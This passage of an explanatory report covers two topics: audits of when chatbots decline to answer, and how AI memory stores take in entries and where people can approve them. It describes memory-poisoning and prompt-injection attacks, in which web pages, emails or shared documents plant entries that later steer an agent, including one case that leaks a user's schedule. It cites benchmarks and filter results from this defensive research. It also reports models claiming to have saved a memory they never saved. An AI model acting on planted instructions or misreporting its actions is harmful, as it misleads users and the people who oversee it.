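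More recent results are mixed. In January 2026, the eleven chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. This test had no malicious prompts, which probably made it easier. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims, so publishing a correction does not guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

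NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A system should be most likely to decline to answer under those conditions.

### How auditors score "I don't know"

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a broader audit of news answers, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists assessed more than 3,000 replies. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sources, and 20% had major accuracy problems (EBU, 2025). In an example from DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an assistant still named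 Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists both refusing a legitimate news question and an over-confident tone as faults. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises a separate NewsGuard audit that treated refusals more favourably. Of 570 chatbot replies, 245 debunked the disinformation and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard grouped these together as replies without misinformation, 68% of the total. Its monthly audits count refusals as failures, so under that method only the 245 debunks, or 43%, would have counted as successes.

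NPR's scoring had no category for a non-answer. A reply counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate yes or no, or with a direct challenge to a leading question. "I found no reliable report of this" would probably not have counted, although it may be the most honest reply in the first hours after a false claim appears. Before comparing chatbots by their published failure rates, a company should check whether declining counts as a failure.

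### Legal research tools

The legal audit separates wrong answers from missing ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering, then graded the replies by hand. They called a reply "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and "incomplete" if the tool refused, did not address the question or gave a correct answer without citing an authority. The last column below shows the hallucinated share, excluding incomplete replies.

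| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated when complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | nearly half |

Ask Practical Law AI gave the fewest complete answers, yet nearly half of those were wrong or misattributed. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete replies to its narrow store, which holds articles by the company's own lawyers and no cases or statutes. The system often had nothing to answer from, so its incomplete replies don't show that it was good at judging when to answer.

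NPR found something similar in the AI summaries that search engines place above their links. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the false claim. Google showed one for all but three queries, and most of its summaries did debunk the claim. The companies disclose little about when a summary appears, so a missing summary may not reflect any judgement about the evidence.

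Lexis+ AI should have declined when Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Instead, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so a lawyer would have had to open the case and read it to find the mistake. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They did not observe lawyers at work, so their audit cannot show how many such errors would reach a client or a court. The audit also dates from spring 2024, and LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool before the paper appeared.

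For 22 questions based on a mistaken view of the law, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources. NewsGuard would label a similar reply a non-response and include it in its fail rate. The first rule seems better for measuring honesty, and NewsGuard's for measuring whether users leave knowing that the claim is false.

### Telling people that the system declined

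Researchers usually estimate the benefit of declining by simulation. They take the decisions people made on their own and assume that people would decide the same way after an AI declined. Two experiments tested that assumption.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photographs because it was unsure, but participants did not know it had deferred on all of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The table gives the share of photographs they judged correctly. The two approximate figures are calculated from the averages in the paper.

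| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not told that the model deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign of a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, though the researchers had no timing data to test this.

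Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. The prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right but lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong. Photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too, and people followed its predictions more when they were unsure. When they saw both the warning and the prediction, the prediction cancelled most of the warning's benefit. This is a reason to doubt scoring rules such as GRACE's, which count a warning followed by a best guess as an abstention.

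*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 259 clinicians. The cases described hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. Each cause has its own treatment. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with a tool that rated the likelihood of each cause. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions, alongside any remaining predictions.

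The results below cover only the causes for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Model deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed nearly all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. When the model deferred, clinicians missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, for this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

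The researchers' first explanation is that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted it. Another possible explanation is that clinicians thought more readily of the causes with a visible score than of the one without.

The experiment was limited because the clinicians answered an online survey, with no patient in front of them. They also always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may account for part of the change from that baseline. The two AI groups were randomised, and they missed needed treatments at almost the same rate. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so the deferral let through fewer wrong predictions than a real tool would.

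Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Those 78 were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

In the wildlife study, the AI either gave its only prediction or gave nothing, whereas the clinicians saw other predictions alongside the one it withheld. A partial answer from the staff assistant is closer to what the clinicians saw. If it gives an employee the £120 hotel limit for Leeds and adds that it found no meal allowance, she may conclude that the company doesn't pay for meals, much as some clinicians may have read a deferral as "no". Neither experiment tested written answers from a knowledge store, so this misreading is only a plausible risk, but it is a reason to test partial answers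 on employees before relying on them.

### Hedged answers

A system can also answer and express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I would say it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, so each is probably based on about 25 judgements, and small differences between phrases mean little.

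A strong hedge therefore has almost the same effect as a refusal, while "fairly sure" still leads most people to accept the answer. This fits *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), in which 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 such phrases. Taken together, their estimates rose steadily as the wording became more confident.

If people take a system's stated confidence roughly at face value, that confidence has to match how often the system is right. Models do poorly at this, as their inflated confidence ratings in RefusalBench showed. An assistant that writes "I'm fairly sure" before every answer doesn't help an employee pick out the bad ones. Too much doubt is also a problem, since people will ignore a right answer that begins with "I'm not sure".

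The position of a caveat probably matters too. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such replies as debunks. Anyone who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen a false claim attributed to a respectable source, without the caveat.

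### What declining costs

When a chatbot declines to answer, its user may turn to a worse source. NPR found that ordinary search results left false narratives unchallenged more often than chatbots did, even though it counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. For questions like these, a user who leaves the chatbot for a search engine may be more likely to see only the false version. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him, and few English speakers would have found it by searching themselves.

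Microsoft responded to NPR's test by turning off Bing's summaries for the failed queries that NPR passed on, so users now get only the links. Whether they are better off depends on those links. The test covered only narratives that governments were promoting, and NPR ran the searches itself rather than observing what people do after a refusal.

A second possible drawback is that users learn to ignore the system. They would have good reason to if it often declined questions that its documents answer, as CustomGPT.ai's product did in the test by Do Rosario and colleagues. An employee who noticed this would stop treating "I found nothing" as evidence about the company's policies. Neither experiment on declining could detect such learning, because Bondi and colleagues' survey took less than half an hour and Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician only six cases with AI.

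A refusal to answer is likely to do the most harm where other help is scarce. A law firm whose research tool declines can search its other databases, but someone representing himself in court may have nowhere else to look. He is also less likely to notice a wrong answer, and Magesh and colleagues warn that tools which accept a false premise are a particular risk for such litigants. Since he has more to lose from both refusals and errors, the general argument does not settle whether a tool for him should decline more or less often than one for lawyers.

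The Social Science Research Council carries the results of a NewsGuard audit in seven languages. The fail rate, which combines false answers with non-responses, was 55% in Russian, 43% in English and about 34% in French. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Russian speakers received more false answers or more non-responses. The distinction matters because false answers call for more caution, while non-responses call for better sources.

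### What a useful non-answer contains

A reply that declines should tell the user what the system searched, what is missing and where to go next. For the Berlin question, the staff assistant could write: "I found no hotel limit for Germany. I searched the travel and expenses policies, which cover only UK hotels. The finance team can tell you whether there is a separate overseas policy."

Naming the documents makes it harder for an employee to mistake a failed search for a rule, as the clinicians may have done. It also lets her point out that a policy she knows of is missing from the store. Naming a contact makes her less likely to ask a colleague who once paid £180. The reply opens with the statement that there is no answer, so she is less likely to miss it, as a reader might have missed Meta AI's caveat. The reply also leaves out the £120 figure, because the wildlife experiment suggests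 that people rely on a guess even when they know the system is unsure.

That last choice is debatable. The UK limit is accurate and might help an employee who has to book tonight, whereas the wildlife model's guesses were wrong half the time. If the assistant includes the UK limit, it should label the £120 as such and not present it as an estimate for Berlin.

Neither experiment tested a reply like this. Participants in the wildlife study read "AI model deferred" and the clinicians read "the model defers to you", with no reason or next step. The reasons for each part of the longer reply are therefore inferences from how people reacted to much shorter ones. A company could check them by giving half its staff the short reply and half the long one, then comparing how many find the correct limit and how long they take.

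## How do new entries get into a store, and where can a person approve them?

Users rarely ask a system to save anything. ChatGPT and Hermes, an AI agent from Nous Research, automatically select what to keep and, by default, save it without user approval. A person could still review each entry before it takes effect, but the best time to request that review depends on what triggered the save.

### Four routes into memory

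*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which agents write to their memories, distinguished by what starts the write and what decides its content. The last column of the table is an inference from how each route works.

| Route | What starts it | What decides the content | When a person could see it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit instruction | Someone tells the system to remember something | The instruction itself | At once, in the conversation |
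| Standing policy | The system meets information that seems worth keeping | The model, following a general rule in its prompt | In the conversation, if the system stops to ask |
| Summarising | A session fills up or ends | The model, following a prompt for summaries | Often only later, because the user may have left |
| Task to procedure | The system finishes a task and judges the steps reusable | The model | After the task, often only later |

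Asking an employee to confirm a new entry adds little if she has just typed "Remember that finance wants itemised hotel receipts", because she has already decided what the staff assistant should save. Confirmation is more useful when the assistant mistakes a sentence in a document for an instruction from her, since the prompt would show her an instruction she never gave. This mistake can happen because a language model receives her message, the retrieved documents and any emails as one stream of text.

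The false £180 note came from a standing policy. Developers often tell the model to save whatever is relevant or important, and Dash, Ge and colleagues found such wording in the agent OpenClaw. This leaves almost the whole decision to the model. Asking immediately would help most here, because the employee who mentioned the trade fair is still there to explain it.

When a conversation ends or approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the model summarises it and the program saves the summary. According to Dash, Ge and colleagues, the prompts for this step typically include no instruction to separate trusted from untrusted sources. A claim from a web page can therefore end up next to something the user said, with nothing to tell them apart.

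The fourth route produces saved procedures. Suppose the assistant files an expense claim for a hotel in Berlin, gets an error, and succeeds after entering the hotel under "other expenses", which is the wrong category. It may save these steps as the way to file overseas claims. Some agents also revise a procedure each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, which makes the wrong category harder to correct. A person who approves the first version would also need to review later revisions.

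### How rarely users ask

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people who had donated their chat histories. ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without a detected request from the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, which the study quotes, ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask".

The researchers found 84 requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "save". The terms they list are English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Even if it missed half of all requests, the system would still have initiated more than 90% of entries.

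They also found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. That makes invented facts less of a worry, but a grounded entry can still mislead. The £180 note, for example, would probably count as grounded.

A larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, also found few explicit requests. Only 0.6% of its 12,112 memories, from 766 users, showed signs of one. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and does not explain how he identified requests. GPT-5 did most of the labelling, so the difference between this 0.6% and the earlier 4% may be due to the methods as much as the users.

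Most of the entries in the larger audit were mundane, such as a preference for short answers. But 703 of them, from more than a quarter of the users, contained identifying information about other people, including children, colleagues and former partners. Asking the user for approval would not protect these people, who don't know the entries exist. Two entries contained working credentials that users had typed in to get help. The users would probably have rejected these entries if asked to approve them before they were saved.

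OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash, Wu and colleagues nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample, so the 35% is approximate.

*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users about its memory feature. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered, and they wanted to see and control more of it. They may still not want to confirm every entry. In the conversations that Dash, Wu and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved about two entries per conversation, so asking for approval every time would have interrupted each one about twice.

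### Planting entries in a test

Dash, Ge and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure how easily an outsider can get harmful content into an agent's memory. The attacker in the test controls only content the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a file, and cannot read the memory, edit it, or write as the user.

Each of the 3,240 test cases has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task that involves the attacker's text, and the testers then check whether the harmful content is in its memory. In the second, a user asks a related question, and the testers check whether the saved entry changes what the agent does. A language model judges both results, and the researchers compared a sample of its judgements with human judgements.

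| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that got content saved | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Saved entries that affected the later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Attacks that succeeded at both steps | about 5% | about 43% |

The average success rate at the first step was 50.46%, midway between the rates of two very different systems. The last row is the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. By that measure, Hermes was about eight times as vulnerable as OpenClaw.

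Dash, Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent writes to and reads from its memory. Hermes saves more and loads its whole memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads a saved entry only if it searches its memory. Saving and loading more helps Hermes remember harmful entries as well as useful ones.

The test used the agents' default settings, with no person approving entries, and only one model, GPT-OSS 120B. For email, chat messages and web pages, the testers put the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, which a real system might not do. They also didn't test memories shared by several users. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against the staff assistant, whose notes go to everyone.

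### Why filters for prompt injection miss some attacks

Prompt injection is outside text that a model mistakes for instructions. Several products filter incoming text for it, and a developer might expect these filters to protect memory too. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four of these filters on MPBench's attacks and on harmless text.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Harmless text flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
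| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as the filter, had the best balance. It detected 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. The latter are harder to detect because a false statement about where staff should log in, for example, can be worded exactly like a true one. The agent saves it because its policy is to save useful facts.

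Retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 38% to 48%, and raised its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. An adapted PromptArmor did slightly worse than the original. Dash, Ge and colleagues conclude that defences should examine what the agent is about to save and where it came from, because the incoming text alone often doesn't reveal the problem.

### Planted memories in shipped products

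Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that over 60 days, the company's security researchers found 50 distinct attempts by 31 ordinary businesses to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources. The businesses included health and financial services, and one security vendor. They had no access to anyone's assistant, so each attempt relied on a user clicking a button or link on the business's website or in an email.

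These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants saved the entries or how many users got biased advice, and its story of a finance chief who chooses the wrong supplier is fictional. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. A confirmation prompt suits this kind of attack well because the user is present and has asked only for a summary, so a request to remember the company would look out of place.

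In a separate article on securing AI memory, Microsoft credits researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror with reporting more serious weaknesses. It gives a hypothetical example that it says reflects patterns seen in real research. A user opens a shared document that an attacker has prepared, and nothing happens. Days later, during an unrelated conversation, the assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. Dash, Ge and colleagues also cite 2025 reports from Rehberger on memory poisoning in Google's Gemini and from the security company Palo Alto Networks on memory poisoning in Amazon Bedrock.

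The delay makes approval harder. By the time the assistant proposes the change, the user is thinking about something else and may have forgotten the document. If the prompt showed only the new entry, she would have little basis for judging it. Naming the document as the entry's source might make her suspicious.

### Saving when nobody is there to ask

Microsoft points out that memory events usually happen asynchronously, separately from the user's conversation, which disrupts the usual ways of keeping a person involved. An agent can stop to ask the person who requested an email before sending it, but when a program extracts notes after the conversation, nobody is there to approve them.

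Developers work this way partly because extracting notes takes extra computation, which users would otherwise have to wait for. Some entries also depend on more than one conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions to find recurring mistakes, shared preferences and common ways of working. If the staff assistant found a pattern across 40 employees' chats, no single employee could confirm it.

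The simplest option is to hold the entry until a person can review it. Suppose the employee mentions the trade fair late on a Friday and logs off before the assistant proposes its note. The assistant can keep the note out of searches until Monday, then ask her about it or send it to finance. This also delays useful notes, so an employee who asks about the same subject on Saturday gets an answer without them.

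Human approval causes less delay if the system would not have used the entry immediately. In Hermes, a new entry reaches the model's prompt only when the next session starts, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the product's documentation. Reviewing the entry before then causes no delay. In messaging apps, one session can run for weeks, so the time between saving an entry and using it varies a lot.

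The store can also change while an entry waits for approval. For example, a reviewer might approve an edit to the UK hotel limit after finance has already replaced that limit. Hermes records the full entry that a pending edit would change, and rejects the edit if that entry has since changed, even if the reviewer approves it.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The mistake in the Berlin note is much easier to spot if the reviewer sees a few fields besides the claim itself.

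| Field | What it would show for the Berlin note |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Hotel limit in Berlin: £180 a night |
| Source | An employee's chat, with her words: her manager allowed £180 because of a trade fair |
| Scope | Everyone in the company, on any trip to Berlin |
| What it replaces | Nothing; the closest existing entry is the UK limit of £120 |
| Expiry | None proposed |
| Permitted use | A statement of company policy |

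The note's source does not support its scope, because one manager's decision about one trip cannot set a limit for the whole company. The reviewer could narrow the scope to that trip, set the note to expire when the fair ends, and permit its use only as a record of an exception.

The last field draws on the survey by Ding and colleagues, who ask whether a stored item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. They also ask what authority the item has to influence an action, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. For example, a reviewer of the Berlin expense procedure would need to know that the assistant will carry out the steps itself, and in which systems.

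The source field should contain the original words, not just a link or a label. "Source: employee chat" would not reveal the trade fair. But the original words may be private, so a company that sends notes from personal chats to a finance reviewer has to decide how much of the conversation the reviewer may read.

Each entry also needs the right reviewer. The employee can confirm that her manager allowed £180, but only finance can say whether that is a company limit. If the assistant asks her whether to save the note, she may well agree because it matches her experience. A sensible arrangement would let employees approve notes that affect only themselves and send anything shared to the team responsible for the subject. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* supports a similar division, in which agents can read an organisation-wide store but write only to individual users'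 stores.

### Ways to build approval

In the most direct design, a person approves every entry. In Hermes's interactive command line, an owner who has turned approval on gets a prompt before each save. This is workable partly because Hermes's main memory file holds only 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, so a reviewer can read each proposal in full. A staff assistant that proposes 100 notes a month for a shared store needs a less demanding approval process.

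Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a standard format for memory operations that any storage system could use, with an optional approval step. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes to add, delete or merge entries and marks the request as needing approval, or a policy rule sends it for approval.
2. The program compares the request with the current store and computes the difference.
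3. It saves a new entry in a pending state, in which searches cannot find it.
4. A reviewer sees the difference and approves or rejects it. The reviewer can also merge the entry with an existing one or delete an entry that it replaces.
5. The program records who decided, when, and optionally why.

Showing reviewers the difference between the old and new text helps most when existing entries are changed. If merging two travel notes drops the words "within the UK", a reviewer who sees only the merged text may not notice the deletion. It is easy to see when the old and new text are side by side.

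The format has fields for an entry's source, expiry date and confidence, but all are optional. Confidence defaults to 1.0, so an entry whose creator gave no estimate looks completely certain. Approval is off unless the request or a rule turns it on, and automatic expiry of old entries normally skips approval. memorywire is a draft by one author, and its evaluation covers the software but not how well people review entries. Its claim that no memory framework lets a person review writes is hard to reconcile with the products from Nous Research and Anthropic, which offer such a step.

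Quarantine reserves human review for doubtful entries. Amazon Web Services recommends it in *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*. Programs check each input's format, content and relevance to the current task. They block clearly harmful inputs and queue ambiguous ones for a person to review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. The agent keeps working in the meantime. A doubtful entry reaches the queue only if the programs flag it. The £180 note contains no command or forbidden content and fits a conversation about travel, so they might not flag it.

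A company can instead choose entries for review by how much harm they could do. The staff assistant might save "Prefers morning trains" for one employee without review, but send every shared note, spending limit and procedure to a reviewer. This rule would send the £180 note to a reviewer even though it looks harmless. The rule depends on a program classifying each entry correctly, so it is safer to base it on facts, such as which store the entry is going into, than on a model's estimate of the entry's importance.

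memorywire can also learn which entries to wave through. If the reviewer makes the same decision about a pattern often enough, the program starts making that decision automatically and logs it. The danger is that a short run of good entries proves little. Suppose one in 20 proposed hotel notes is bad, and the reviewer catches every bad one. The chance that ten in a row are good is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A rule that stops reviewing after ten approvals would then probably switch review off after the first ten notes, and one in 20 of the later notes would still be bad.

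Another design saves the entry at once, tells the user, and makes the change easy to reverse. Hermes shows a short "Memory updated" line by default, and a more detailed setting previews what changed. Users have less to do than when they must confirm each entry, but an entry takes effect even if they ignore the message. In Anthropic's built-in memory, a log records which agent and session an entry came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. Undoing the £180 note would prevent future errors, but it would not help employees who had already booked hotels.

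Undoing harmful additions works better when entries have a recorded source. Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a store and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it removed harmful entries, kept good ones and prevented the harmful ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while a set of detectors that checked only content scored 0.036. No automatic method that spared the rest of the store could remove harmful instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources. memorywire sends those entries to a person. The benchmark is Munirathinam's own, and 30 entries is a small sample.

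The least demanding design lets users inspect and edit the store whenever they like. This gives them control over the entries they find, but only if they think to look. Interviewees' surprise in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that many users don't think to look.

### What current products ask

Four current products combine these designs differently. The information on ChatGPT comes from Dash, Wu and colleagues' account of OpenAI's documentation, and that on the other three from the companies' own descriptions.

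| Product | Before saving | After saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | May save useful details without asking | Users can review, change or delete entries |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Software filters malicious content and checks explicit writes against the user's intent | Users can view and delete entries or turn memory off; a log records updates for the organisation |
| Hermes | Saves new entries freely unless the owner turns approval on | Shows a notice; users can edit or delete entries |
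| Claude Managed Agents, dreaming | Developers choose automatic updates or review | Developers can discard the result |

Hermes has the most explicit rules for when to ask for approval. With approval on, it prompts the owner immediately if they are at the interactive command line. It holds all other proposed entries, including those from messaging apps and its background review of past conversations, in a list where the owner can accept them one at a time or all at once. With approval off, the background review can add new entries freely, but Hermes still holds its edits and deletions of existing ones.

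Nous Research also warns that a model may output a confirmation that something was saved when it wasn't. Small models often generate a reply promising to remember a fact without calling the program that saves it. A confirmation in the conversation therefore doesn't prove what the store contains, and the approval prompt should come from the program that does the saving, not from the model.

Dreaming gives developers a whole store to review at once. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that the process reads an existing store and past conversations, then writes a new, reorganised store and leaves the original unchanged. Developers can inspect the new store and easily discard it, but checking it could mean comparing all of it with the original. To find one dropped phrase among hundreds of merged notes, a reviewer would need a good display of the differences. The feature was a research preview when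 Anthropic announced it in May 2026.

Neither of Microsoft's articles describes a way for Copilot users to approve an entry before it takes effect. Hermes and dreaming offer one, but both are aimed at people who run or build agents and can be expected to change a setting. Most ChatGPT users never see a comparable choice, so their main protection is to check the list of memories afterwards.

### Official guidance

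Guidance from the large vendors does not require a person to approve every entry. AWS calls each write a trust decision and tells developers to check every path into memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and merges of old entries. It recommends human review only for ambiguous cases. AWS also sells the filters and queues it recommends, and it makes customers responsible for validating what goes into the store.

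Under Microsoft's principles, a system should save only what reflects the user's legitimate intent and record where it came from, and users should be able to review, edit and delete memories. An assistant could follow these principles and still save an entry before showing it to the user. Microsoft also says that a system should recheck each entry for relevance, freshness and tampering when retrieving it.

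Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. An assistant that saves its own mistaken answers and retrieves them later would create such a loop, but Article 15 does not specify whether saving notes counts as learning when the model's weights stay the same. It also does not require human approval of individual entries, and an assistant that only answers questions about travel expenses is unlikely to count as high-risk.

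## Does checking entries before they are saved reduce harm?

In all the experiments here, the checker was either a program or a simulated reviewer who always knew the right answer, never a person. These checks often helped. Agents that saved only correct records of their work did better than agents that saved everything, and programs that screened new entries prevented most of the damage from planted entries. But when language models screened ordinary notes from conversations, they let most of the unsupported notes through and rejected some good ones.

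### When an agent saves its own mistakes

An agent that keeps records of past tasks can use them as examples for later ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how much the choice of records matters. Of their three agents, one writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and one names the type of attack in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 example records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for saving records.

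| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| What a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What a strict "human" approved | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Accuracy here is the share of tasks each agent got right. On health records and driving, agents that saved every entry were less accurate than agents that saved none. With the strict check, accuracy on health records was three times as high as with no check. On network attacks, the rule for saving entries made little difference. The best and worst results differed by 40 tasks out of 1,200, and the agent using the model's check got only five more tasks right than the one with the fixed store.

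Errors spread because the agents copy from the records they retrieve. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembles the one in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record. For example, the health-records agent might look up admissions in the wrong table and save its code. On the next question about admissions, it retrieves and reuses that code, then saves a second record with the same mistake. Because this agent reads four records at a time, on the third question it may retrieve both wrong records and find that they agree.

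To measure the harm from stored errors, the researchers ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved records but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The performance gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the model's check. With the strict check it narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

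The model's check had very different effects on the two agents. For health records, the check was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The final size of the store and the agent's accuracy imply that at least 58% of the records this check approved were wrong. It still raised accuracy a great deal because most of the records it screened were wrong. When the agent saved everything, about 87% of the records were wrong.

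For driving, saving only the records that the judge model approved gave worse results than saving no new records. The starting store held only correct paths, so new records could easily lower its quality. The judge model was told to accept any path that went roughly the right way, stayed on the road and hit nothing, but the test required the path to be close to the correct one. At least 24% of the paths it approved would have failed the test. The driving agent also retrieves only one record per task, so when that record is bad, the agent has no good one to use alongside it.

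The strict "human" was a program that compared each output with the known right answer, because the researchers could not ask a person after every task. A reviewer at a company would not have these answers, since a company that had them for every task would not need the agent. The 38.9% is therefore best read as an upper bound on what a reviewer could achieve by accepting or rejecting records. A person could exceed it only by doing something else, such as correcting a record or noticing that faulty code had produced a right answer by luck.

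Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Strict saving also beat a fixed store when the driving agent ran on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. But a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so checking its records may help less.

### Planted entries

Attackers choose their entries to get past a check, so results for honest mistakes may not apply to attacks. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,227 cases and tests ten models on it. Each case starts with a store of ordinary background entries. One or more false or harmful entries then arrive through a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent, and someone later asks an ordinary question. The main measure is the share of replies that match what the attacker wanted.

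With no defence, 62.6% of replies did. The rate ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for the newer GPT-5. These rates are not comparable with those from MPBench, because the agent chose what to save there, while here every planted entry enters the store unless a defence stops it.

Gao and colleagues divide the cases into three kinds: a single entry that is plainly false, several entries that do harm only when the system reads them together, and an entry that does harm only in a particular later situation.

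| Defence | All cases | Single false entry | Several entries together | Later situation | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Weighting by source | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
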